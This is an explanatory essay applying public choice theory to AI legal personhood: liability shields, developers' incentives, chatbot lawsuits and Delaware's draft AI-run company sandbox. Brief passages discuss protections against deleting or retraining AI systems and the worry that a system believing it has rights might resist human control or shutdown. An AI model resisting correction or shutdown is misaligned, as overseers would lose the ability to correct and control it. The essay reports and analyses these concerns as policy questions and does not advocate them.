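# Interest groups, attachment to AI companions and the politics of AI legal status

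## What is legal status for an AI system, and who might want more or less of it?

The debate over legal status for artificial intelligence is about whether the law should treat an AI system as a holder of rights and duties, and not only as a thing that people make, sell and use. Proposals range from letting an AI system manage a company to giving it full political rights, and some US states have passed laws that rule out any such status. The dispute concerns justice and accountability, but it is also ordinary politics, because each answer would leave some people better off and others worse off, and those people can organise. Public choice theory, the study of politics on the assumption that voters, officials and organised groups respond to incentives, can help predict which of them will organise.

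### Persons in law

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) lists rights that include owning property, going to court, opening a bank account and speaking freely. The duties include paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for negligence. A natural person is a human being whom the law recognises. A juristic person is an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose founder opposes rights for AI systems. He dates the modern juristic person to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company gained the power to own property, make contracts and appear in court as a single entity rather than as a group of merchants.

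The law can grant some of these rights without the others. A child can own property but cannot vote, and a company can own property and sue but cannot vote or marry. Married women in New York generally could not own property in their own names until the state changed its law in 1848, although nobody doubted that they were human beings. In the Netherlands, by Brakel's account, married women could not do so until 1956. Courts have also given a form of personhood to rivers, lagoons and apes. A limited legal status carries some of a person's rights or duties but not the rest.

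Brakel calls the company's bundle "thin" and the citizen's bundle, which includes political rights, "thick". The distinction isn't clear-cut, since US courts have given companies constitutional speech rights, but the two bundles have different justifications. Legislatures made companies legal persons because it was convenient, without considering whether a company could feel pain. Claims to the thick bundle usually rest on having a mind. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reject both bundles for AI systems, for different reasons. They treat consciousness as a requirement for natural personhood, and they judge whether AI systems should be juristic persons by the consequences.

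### Five levels of status

Alexander and Caviola (2026) point out that imposing liability on an AI system, protecting its welfare and giving it political rights are very different kinds of status. Their distinction leads to five levels.

| Level | What the law grants | Closest existing case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No status | Nothing. The system is a thing, and the people and firms behind it answer for harm. | Any software product |
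| 1. Liability-bearing AI entity | An AI system runs a legal entity that answers for harm with its own assets. A human or a company owns the entity. | A limited liability company with a hired manager |
| 2. Protections | Limits on what people may do to the system, such as deleting it. | Animal cruelty law |
| 3. Property and contract | The system itself holds property and makes contracts in its own name. | A foundation, which holds assets though nobody owns it |
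| 4. Full personhood | Everything at level 3, with political rights such as the vote. | An adult citizen |

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, runs a small delivery business with $200,000 in the bank. At level 1, a company owns the vans and the money. If a van hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian sues the company. The company's owner keeps any profit and can replace the agent at any time. Level 2 protections might forbid the owner to erase the agent, even if it earns nothing, but they don't affect who owns the money. At level 3, the $200,000 belongs to the agent, and whoever started the agent has no automatic claim to the money. At level 4, the agent could vote. Brakel objects that someone might make thousands of copies of the agent overnight, and they could vote too.

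The numbers rank how far the law recognises the system itself, but a legislature need not act in that order. A state could protect AI systems from deletion without ever letting one run a company, much as states protect dogs from cruelty without letting them own property.

Much of the argument over level 1 is about the liability shield, a rule that stops creditors and injured people from reaching the owner's assets. If the pedestrian's injuries come to $1 million and the delivery company has only its $200,000, the shield leaves $800,000 unpaid, unless the law also requires insurance or lets the court reach the owner. Brakel warns that a large firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks that the firm would not take under its own name, and let it fail. Alexander and Caviola accept that a badly written law could protect developers in this way. They also warn that, under the present rules,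 a victim may have trouble holding anybody liable when an autonomous agent causes harm and no one can show that a particular human or company was at fault. An AI entity would help that victim if it had enough money of its own, but otherwise it would help only its owner, so a clause on minimum capital or insurance could matter more than whether the law calls the entity a "person".

No US law now recognises an AI system as a legal person. According to Alexander and Caviola, the law has also not settled whether such a system is a product, a service or something else. Four states have passed exclusion laws, which bar AI systems from legal personhood. Delaware, by contrast, is considering the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a type of company managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. It would belong at level 1. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), an AIC could sign contracts,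 own property and face lawsuits. The AIC was still a proposal in late November, when Quinn (2026) described it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

### Why a few large winners can beat many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together, even if they are all rational. A favourable law benefits every member of a group, including those who did nothing to win it. In a large group, each member can see that a single contribution will not change the result and that the benefit will arrive anyway if the others succeed, so each waits for the rest. Olson held that a large group therefore does not act, even when all its members agree on the goal and the method, unless something forces them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so.

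Suppose a rule is worth $50 million to five firms and costs 100 million people $1 each. Each firm gains $10 million and will lobby for the rule, since even a firm that paid for a $3 million campaign alone would come out $7 million ahead. The public loses $100 million, twice what the firms gain, so a $3 million campaign against the rule would be well worth the money for the public as a whole. But few people will lobby to save $1, and a person who gave $1 to that campaign would supply only one three-millionth of its budget. The firms have a concentrated interest, meaning that the gains or losses are large for a few, who therefore organise. The public has a diffuse interest, spread thinly over many people, who seldom do.

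Olson found the pattern in the lobbies of his own day. Business accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies from the 1940s. Trade associations were often tiny, and 153 of 421 in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. Consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers, whom Olson called "forgotten groups", had large common interests but almost no organisation. In his argument, an industry wins on matters that concern it alone, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. Business has less power on questions that divide the whole country, because there it is itself a large, scattered group and faces other organised groups such as trade unions.

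Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson's explanation is that they sell their members something besides lobbying. Membership of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, rose from 163,000 in 1933 to more than 1.5 million two decades later, while the state farm bureaus set up insurance companies and cooperatives that generally kept their benefits for members. Olson saw almost no evidence that farmers joined for the lobbying, which was a by-product. People who use companion systems (chatbots that serve for friendship, romance or emotional support) could organise the same way, at least in principle. They are numerous and scattered, but an app or an online forum may already have gathered them for other reasons.

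Olson also acknowledged that his theory was "not at all sufficient" to explain religious lobbies, or philanthropic ones, which speak up for some group other than their own supporters. A campaign for the rights of AI systems is philanthropic in this sense, and some of the opposition to it is religious. Olson suggested that his theory might still fit such people if their cause promises an unlimited benefit, because even a minute share of it can outweigh what a member contributes. Someone who believes that AI systems could suffer in vast numbers, or that giving them rights could end human control, may reason this way and give time and money that the $1 example would not predict.

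### What industries, moralists and voters bring

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied the argument to government regulation. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), an economics magazine, he took from Olson the premise that a compact group of producers will organise better than its customers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In his account, this happens because politicians need votes and money. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to elect someone more obliging. The voters whom each favour hurts a little will not defend the legislator, because finding out about the harm would be more trouble to them than the harm itself.

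His example was the oil import quotas, which by his figures cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. Refiners still preferred the quotas, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. So an industry often prefers a rule from the state to money, especially a rule that keeps rivals out.

Stigler's evidence was uneven. He compared the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also looser where roads were good, which is just as likely if governments act in the public interest. He also studied when states began to license eleven occupations, but more than half of his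 estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A later critic in ProMarket judged that his most famous line "overclaims".

A milder version of Stigler's theory holds up better. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman kept Stigler's broad insight but added that rules with real health or safety benefits can still favour large firms, which can more easily afford drug trials or compliance with banking rules. A law on AI systems could likewise both protect the public and favour the biggest developers. Stigler also recognised that people who stand to lose from a law can weaken, delay or stop it if they can profitably act together. States with many livestock, for instance, were slower to license vets, whose customers were an identifiable group of farmers.

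Money is seldom the only motive behind a law. The best-known account of how profit and principle combine is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they object to drink. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they gain customers when bars are closed. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. Yandle argued that such efforts succeed most often when the "solution" to a broad public concern also moves money towards some group. He expected the resulting rules to last because each comes out of a costly political bargain that the winners will defend.

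In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle reported that scholars had used the idea to explain matters as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Such wide use calls for caution, because almost every law has someone who profits from it and someone who approves of it, so finding such a pair proves little. The two must also want the same rule. A company that wants a liability shield and a campaigner who wants AI systems protected from deletion both favour "legal status for AI", but the company is asking for level 1 and the campaigner for level 2.

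Finally, voters can reward or punish a politician over an issue on which they would never lobby. Economists usually see voters as rationally ignorant, meaning that they don't learn about policy because it takes effort and one vote is very unlikely to change the result. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan goes further and argues that voters are rationally irrational. In his view, people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they indulge the enjoyable ones when being wrong would do them little harm. Suppose a referendum offers policy A, which is worth $10,000 more to a voter than policy B. If the chance that one vote decides the result is one in ten million, the expected cost of mistakenly voting for B is $10,000 multiplied by that chance, or a tenth of a cent. If the same person chose the wrong car, they would bear the whole loss, so they would check their beliefs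 before buying.

Caplan supports the model with examples but concedes that they do not prove it. In one, Stalin let Marxist doctrine ruin Soviet biology but kept it away from physics because he wanted the atomic bomb. Caplan also thinks that people answering a survey have about as little reason to think hard as people casting a vote, and this would apply to polls on whether chatbots have feelings. A voter can believe that a chatbot suffers, or that no machine ever could, without facing personal consequences for being wrong. The theory therefore predicts firm opinions based on little evidence, but not which opinion will be more common.

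The groups with the most at stake are AI developers, the states and law firms that sell company forms, people attached to companion systems, advocates of AI rights, and opponents who want to write level 0 into law. Some of these groups are small and rich, some are large and scattered, and some act from conviction. A new law can also change which groups are organised and what they want, which political scientists call policy feedback. Which groups gain at which level, and do they want the same changes?

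## Do AI developers gain from giving their systems legal status?

An AI developer could gain from level 1, where an AI system runs an entity that pays for harm from its own assets, because the entity would absorb losses that might otherwise fall on the developer. This gain may be modest, because company law already offers much of the same protection. From level 2 upwards, the developer would mostly lose, since each further right for the system would reduce the developer's control over valuable property.

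| Level | What a developer could gain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No status | Ownership, full control and all the earnings | Damages for harm, unless a court or a statute excuses it |
| 1. Liability-bearing AI entity | A cap on what it pays when the system causes harm | The capital it puts in, and the cost of any compulsory insurance |
| 2. Protections | A claim to speak for the systems in its care | Freedom to delete or retrain them |
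| 3. Property and contract | Distance from the harm they cause, and fees for computing power | Their earnings |
| 4. Full personhood | Influence over AI voters, if it still controls their training | Ownership |

### Why an owner may want the entity to be poor

A liability shield is worth more to an owner when the shielded entity has little money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the standard explanation. A person or company is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leads to $100,000 in damages just like one that leads to $30,000, because either would cost them everything they own. Shavell concluded that such people take up too many dangerous activities and may spend too little on making them safe.

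Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's AI agent runs a chemical plant that earns $3 million a year and has a 2% chance each year of an accident that causes $500 million of harm. The expected harm is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it expects to lose $7 million a year, so it closes the plant.

Now suppose the developer puts the plant into an entity that holds $20 million. An accident would bankrupt the entity, but the developer would lose only the $20 million. Its expected payment is 2% of that sum, or $0.4 million a year, so it keeps the plant open for an expected net gain of $2.6 million. Victims bear the other $9.6 million of expected harm. The developer will keep the plant open whenever the entity's capital is below $150 million, because 2% of that capital is then less than $3 million.

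Safety spending falls for the same reason. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of an accident, preventing $5 million of expected harm a year. The system would be well worth buying, but the owner would not buy it because it would save the entity only 1% of $20 million, or $0.2 million. The entity would need more than $100 million before the purchase paid for itself.

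Shavell's model generalises this. Let *x* be the cost of the care someone takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. But someone who is indifferent to risk and has assets *y* smaller than *L* will choose the level that minimises *x* + *p(x)y*. If *y* is small enough, they take no care at all.

This result assumes strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes them pay only if they were careless. Proper care removes the liability, so even people who could not pay in full may choose to take proper care. However, careful people don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so a negligence rule would not lead an owner to close a plant that is too dangerous to run even with proper care.

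Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a buyer who is indifferent to risk therefore buys none. The law could instead require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve decisions but may also shut out people with little money whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful otherwise. An insurer of AI-run companies would therefore need a way to judge how safely an AI agent behaves.

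A high minimum might benefit the largest developers. Unlike a start-up, a firm with billions of dollars can put $150 million into an entity, so a rule that protects victims would also keep out smaller rivals, much as Stigler and Peltzman would expect.

The European Parliament took up a version of level 1 in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for paying for any damage they caused. The aim, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), was to give victims a legal person to claim from when nobody could trace the harm to a human's fault. Critics shared Brakel's worry that owners would use such entities for risky work. They added that even if the law required a robot's creator to fund its account, the money could be gone before anyone sued. In the plant example, an entity would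 need $500 million to pay its victims in full, and with only $20 million it would cover 4% of their losses.

### What would AI status add to an ordinary subsidiary?

This arithmetic doesn't depend on AI. A developer could put the plant into an ordinary subsidiary with $20 million today, hire a human manager and expect roughly the same profit. US courts sometimes "pierce the veil", meaning they make a company's owners pay its debts, but only on narrow grounds. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit against the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, sets out Florida's test. The owner must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no independent existence, used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff by doing so. Owning and controlling all the shares is not enough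 to meet this test.

The liability shield might be harder to pierce if an AI agent ran the company. Owners who leave every decision to the agent can argue that they never dominated the company, although a plaintiff could answer that whoever trains the agent and can replace it has complete control. Agents would also make it cheaper to divide a business into many entities. An ordinary subsidiary needs people to run it, which limits how many an owner can set up. If agents could run entities at almost no cost, the owner of 100 sites with $20 million in total assets, split evenly, could put each site in its own entity, and a victim at one site could then reach only $200,000.

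A new kind of entity may also help the people behind it because courts have no settled rules for it. In the 1980s a group of states tried to control the world tin market through the International Tin Council, an organisation they had created. The Council borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that would make the states pay. A law on AI-run companies, such as the one Delaware is considering, could prevent a similar outcome by stating when a court may hold the owner liable.

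But a liability shield protects a developer only as the owner of an entity, not as the maker of a faulty product. In the Character.AI case, the judge let the plaintiff proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot, although Google said that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Eric Goldman, a law professor who criticized the ruling, took it to mean that any company that supplies a language model for somebody else's product might be strictly liable for resulting harm (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). On that reading, a plaintiff could still sue the developer of the model that runs an AI-managed company over the model's design, whoever owned the company.

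Making an agent a legal person does not automatically free the people it works for from liability. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even though those employees are full legal persons. A developer would need a rule that holds the AI system alone responsible for its decisions, and some legislatures have already barred the defence that an AI system acted by itself.

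Developers can also ask for protection directly, without changing AI systems' legal status. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law on chatbots but were more lenient toward companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could cover popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general, whose office may lack the staff for it. Arizona's extra rules for children covered only minors who held an account. Hawaii's disclosure duties depended on whether the company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor.

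Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Transformer inferred from the bills' similar wording that somebody had coordinated them, but Google did not answer its questions about the company's role. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the rules for children because, it said, a company cannot verify a user's age without invading their privacy. In mid-March the bills were still moving through the legislatures, and Nebraska's already looked likely to fail, so they are evidence only of what Google wanted.

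None of these protections depended on giving a chatbot legal status. Bills of this type usually require a chatbot to remind users that it is not human, so a company can support one bill that both limits lawsuits and denies the chatbot's humanity. Ohio's House Bill 469, an exclusion bill from 2025, combines the two more directly. It would bar AI systems from every form of legal personhood and protect parent companies from liability for AI-related harm caused by their subsidiaries, unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing (Ehrett 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*). A developer with a careless subsidiary might be better protected by that bill, at level 0, than by a level 1 law with strict capital rules.

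### Why levels 2 to 4 would cost developers more

Level 2 would interfere with a developer's daily work. Developers retrain systems to correct faults, and they retire old models to free computing power for new ones, sometimes over their users' protests. A ban on deletion alone would cost little, because a stored copy of a model takes up only disk space, but a duty to keep the model running would be expensive. If each retired model cost $5 million a year to run and a developer retired four models a year, the bill would reach $100 million a year after five years and keep rising. Limits on retraining could do even more damage, because a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw might need permission to fix it.

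*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights for AI systems can coexist with human safety if the law balances the rights of AI systems and humans and follows due process. That would address the fear that no one could switch off a system with rights. But due process would mean delay and legal fees for developers, whereas today an engineer can simply stop the program.

At level 3 the developer would lose the system's earnings. If an agent made $1 million a year in its own name, its developer would receive only what the agent agreed to pay for services such as computing power, and the agent might find a cheaper supplier. The developer could try to recover the loss by contract. Suppose the agent owned the chemical plant that earns $3 million a year, but owed its developer $2.5 million a year for the cost of creating the agent. The developer would then collect most of the earnings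 as a lender, and lenders are not normally liable for harm their borrowers cause. Unless the law restricted such debts, level 3 could give developers another liability shield.

Level 4 would end the developer's ownership, because nobody can own a citizen. Ehrett, who writes for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, still expects personhood to make developers more powerful. An AI system cannot exist outside the hardware it runs on, so in his view the companies that own the data centres would become its custodians and represent its interests in politics. This is a forecast, and he gives no example. The law also generally requires guardians to put their ward's interests before their own, so a developer that sold its ward's work and kept the money would risk being sued. The idea is more plausible at level 2, where the developer would still own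 the system. If a regulator ordered a shutdown, the developer could resist the order in the system's name while protecting its own revenue.

### What companies have argued in court

The usual example of a company calling its chatbot a person rests on a tribunal's interpretation of an argument by Air Canada. Jake Moffatt booked flights with the airline in November 2022 after their grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrote that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, said this "in effect" treated the chatbot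 as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

"Separate legal entity" was therefore the tribunal's description of Air Canada's argument, and the airline may never have used the phrase. An employee represented the airline in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, so the argument is poor evidence of a considered strategy. It is even weaker evidence about AI developers, since Air Canada was only using a chatbot to serve customers.

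Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims because users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. It also argued that its app was a service and not a product, which would have put it outside product liability law.

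People have disagreed about how close this came to claiming rights for a machine. An Associated Press report said that the developers' lawyers thought chatbots deserved First Amendment protection. Ehrett similarly quotes the company's brief as saying that the amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". But the brief's example of a non-human speaker was a corporation, and according to the court, the company relied on its users' rights. Goldman pointed out that Garcia had not sued the chatbot and that the chatbot's rights were never in dispute. The judge had written in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and that the Bill of Rights does not protect it. Goldman dismissed this footnote as a "strawman".

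In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the company to assert its users' rights, much as an earlier court had allowed a beer seller to challenge a ban on sales to young men. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. In considering whether the output was expressive, she drew on another case, in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. Conway also ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not about the ideas in the conversations. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

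In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the security expert Schneier (2026) writes that the judge accepted neither of the company's arguments. That is a little too strong, but he finds a similar pattern elsewhere. He thinks AI companies want a system's output to count as human speech when someone tries to regulate it, and as the machine's own doing when it causes harm. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, OpenAI invoked the First Amendment and also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Elon Musk's company xAI told a Colorado court that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, was an expressive act. After Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a code update that it described as independent of the model.

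The pattern doesn't prove a plan, since defence lawyers routinely offer every argument that might work, including ones that fit badly together. But these two claims undermine each other, because the more a company insists that a machine acted by itself, the harder it is to show that a person made the expressive choice. Legal status would make the conflict harder to avoid, because if the system were a separate person, the developer could no longer assume that the system's words were the developer's own protected speech. A company that benefits from both descriptions therefore has some reason to leave its systems at level 0, with their position undefined.

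### What developers say about AI rights

Public statements from developers are at least consistent with that interest. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wrote that companies should build AI for people and "not to be a person". Three months later he told Axios that superintelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human ability across many fields, must be "subservient to humans" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026) denies that AI systems have feelings, consciousness or rights. It argues that controlling a system more intelligent than people is already an immense challenge, and might be impossible if the system believed it had rights.

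Suleyman's opposition to rights for AI systems is conditional. Christopher (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*, reported that he was still warning against such attempts in early November. A few days later, Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported that he would consider rights for AI systems if he saw evidence that they were conscious. Microsoft also has an interest in keeping its systems as property, since a system with rights would be harder to sell, change or switch off. Suleyman's statements cannot show whether safety or property matters more, because a sincere concern for either would lead an executive to say much the same things.

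The property explanation fits Anthropic less well. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its AI system, Claude, describing the values and behaviour it wants, and it uses this document in training. In passages that Suleyman quotes, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman objects that this trains Claude to expect that it may deserve rights. A company that cared only about keeping its property would have little reason to raise the possibility, although it might hope to attract customers or employees who share the concern. However, moral caution is different from asking for legal status. As long as its measures are voluntary, Anthropic can decide what Claude's welfare requires and change its mind, which a level 2 law would not allow.

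No developer asked for its system to become a legal person in any of these lawsuits, bills and statements. Companies might ask more quietly, through lobbyists, but US federal lobbying reports may not show this, because companies must list the issues and bills they lobbied on but need not disclose which side they took. A company's comments on a draft law for AI-run entities would reveal more, especially its comments on the minimum capital clause. A developer that wanted a liability shield would ask for a low minimum, while one that wanted to keep out smaller rivals would ask for a high one.

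## Who else profits from companies run by AI agents?

Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would benefit the state treasury, Delaware's lawyers and registration firms, and perhaps the start-up helping to design the programme, as well as the companies' owners. The draft requires a minimum amount of capital but leaves the figure to the Secretary of State, who also hopes the new companies will bring in fees. A lower minimum would attract more companies but give less protection to the people they might harm.

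### What Delaware's draft would allow

A state committee proposed the bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), to the Delaware General Assembly in June 2026 after studying business uses of AI for a year. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial during which the state can waive some of its rules. For now, AICs could exist only inside the sandbox.

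An AI agent would manage each AIC without routine human supervision. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one member, an owner who puts in the money and receives the profits, and that member would have to name a human representative. The agent would own nothing. The member could retrain it, replace it or dissolve the company at any time, and every applicant would have to swear that it could shut the agent down. If the member went bankrupt or ceased to exist, the company would have to close, so an agent could never own itself.

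The bill defines "person" to include an AI agent only where the word refers to an AIC's manager, and the definition gives the agent no rights of its own. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a post on a blog about insurance for company directors, calls the AIC "a form of legal personhood". The company is a legal person, like any other company, but the agent remains the member's property.

Supporters have sometimes said the draft gives the agent more power than it does. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was its main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that agents could do almost anything a company does, even file lawsuits. Under the June text, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

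One clause in the draft would help people who sue an AIC. Many legal claims, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under the clause, a court would presume that the agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can work out, and that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. The company could try to rebut these presumptions, but the plaintiff would not have to start by proving that software has intentions.

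### Who would decide, and who could watch

Only organisations formed under Delaware law could apply to the sandbox, and their AICs could do business only with other organisations, not with consumers. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. These disclosures would help a supplier decide whether to ask for payment in advance, but they would not help people who never agreed to deal with the company, such as a pedestrian hit by its van.

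A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also sit on it or send someone in their place. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary of State would appoint two others. Four legislators would attend without a vote. Six votes would be enough for a decision, so the governor's and Secretary's six appointees could admit an applicant without support from any of the other officials. Nobody could appeal the decision.

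Admission could be worth more to a company than the shield. An applicant may ask for exemptions from state regulations, licensing requirements and other provisions of Delaware law, although criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it. No one on the committee that proposed the bill seems to know which rules would be affected. The committee's chair, Patrick Callahan, told Spotlight Delaware that "we'll find out when people apply".

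The public might not find out, because records that companies submit to the committee would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn considers this the proposal's big question about transparency. The committee could share the records with other regulators. It would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional.

The timing of that report weakens one of the supporters' main arguments. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), John Nay, chief executive of the start-up Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write that this would leave the legislature "a full record for deciding how to legislate". But the final report would be due up to six months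 after the last test ended. If the sandbox opened six months after enactment and a test ran until it closed, the report could arrive six months after the Act expired. Legislators would have to vote on an extension before the Act expired, perhaps with only the interim reports that the committee had chosen to publish.

The bill also needs the votes of three-fifths of all members of each chamber, because each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000 and Delaware's constitution requires that majority for a new tax. That means 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators, so nine senators could block it.

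### How much protection would an owner get?

The member would not be liable for an AIC's debts merely because it owned the company. Nor could a plaintiff argue that the AIC was only the member's instrument or agent if the company was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act took place. To meet that standard, its assets would have to exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. It would also need "sufficient capital" for its line of business, but the draft does not define "sufficient."

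Even a well-funded AIC would not protect a member that used it for fraud or a "willful" violation of law. The draft counts a violation as willful if the person should have known that the law prohibited such conduct, so carelessness about the law could be enough. A member would also lose protection if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Members would remain liable for their own conduct, so a member that trained its agent carelessly could be sued for the training even if it was not liable for what the agent later did.

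Two other clauses seem to conflict. Suppose the delivery company with $200,000 in the bank, whose van causes $1 million of harm, had no debts before the crash, and the minimum capital is $100,000. If a court accepted that $200,000 was enough for a delivery business, the company was adequately capitalised at the time of the crash and the shield would hold. But the draft also requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets creditors enforce this duty. After the crash the company owes $1 million, so it would need more than $1.1 million in assets, and the member would have to pay in more than $900,000. Read literally, this duty would make the shield almost worthless. Another clause, however, states that the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

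Even if the duty to add money prevailed, an owner could limit their losses by making the member a limited liability company (LLC) with little money. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but no clause requires it to stay that way. If the LLC had only $50,000 left by the time of the crash, the pedestrian could collect $250,000 at most. The judgment-proof problem would then recur in the member company. The committee could address this by making continued funding a condition of admission.

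This uncertainty may explain why critics have raised opposite objections to the shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it looked too generous and that nobody had justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubted that an AIC would give owners the protection its supporters intend, according to Jenkins's *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* (2026). Jenkins, who writes for a website read by corporate lawyers, asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet" from liability, a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

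Two smaller clauses favour the state and the owner over victims. If an AIC became insolvent, the state could collect its unpaid annual tax before anyone else was paid. The AIC would also have to reimburse its member for most costs of lawsuits the member faced as its owner, using the same account that pays victims' compensation.

### Who wants the AIC?

Delaware has been open about its financial interest. More than two million companies have their legal home there, and according to Spotlight Delaware their taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. At a meeting in June 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The Secretary also said that, if the tests go well, the state wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law.

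Delaware would earn almost nothing from the sandbox. A hundred AICs would pay a total of $100,000 a year, and the law would limit application fees to roughly what the programme costs to run. To add just 1% to the $2 billion, Delaware would need 20,000 AICs. The gain would be smaller if some of them would otherwise have registered as ordinary LLCs, which paid $300 a year in 2025. The state therefore stands to earn much more from a permanent law that lets companies register without a committee's approval than from a small trial.

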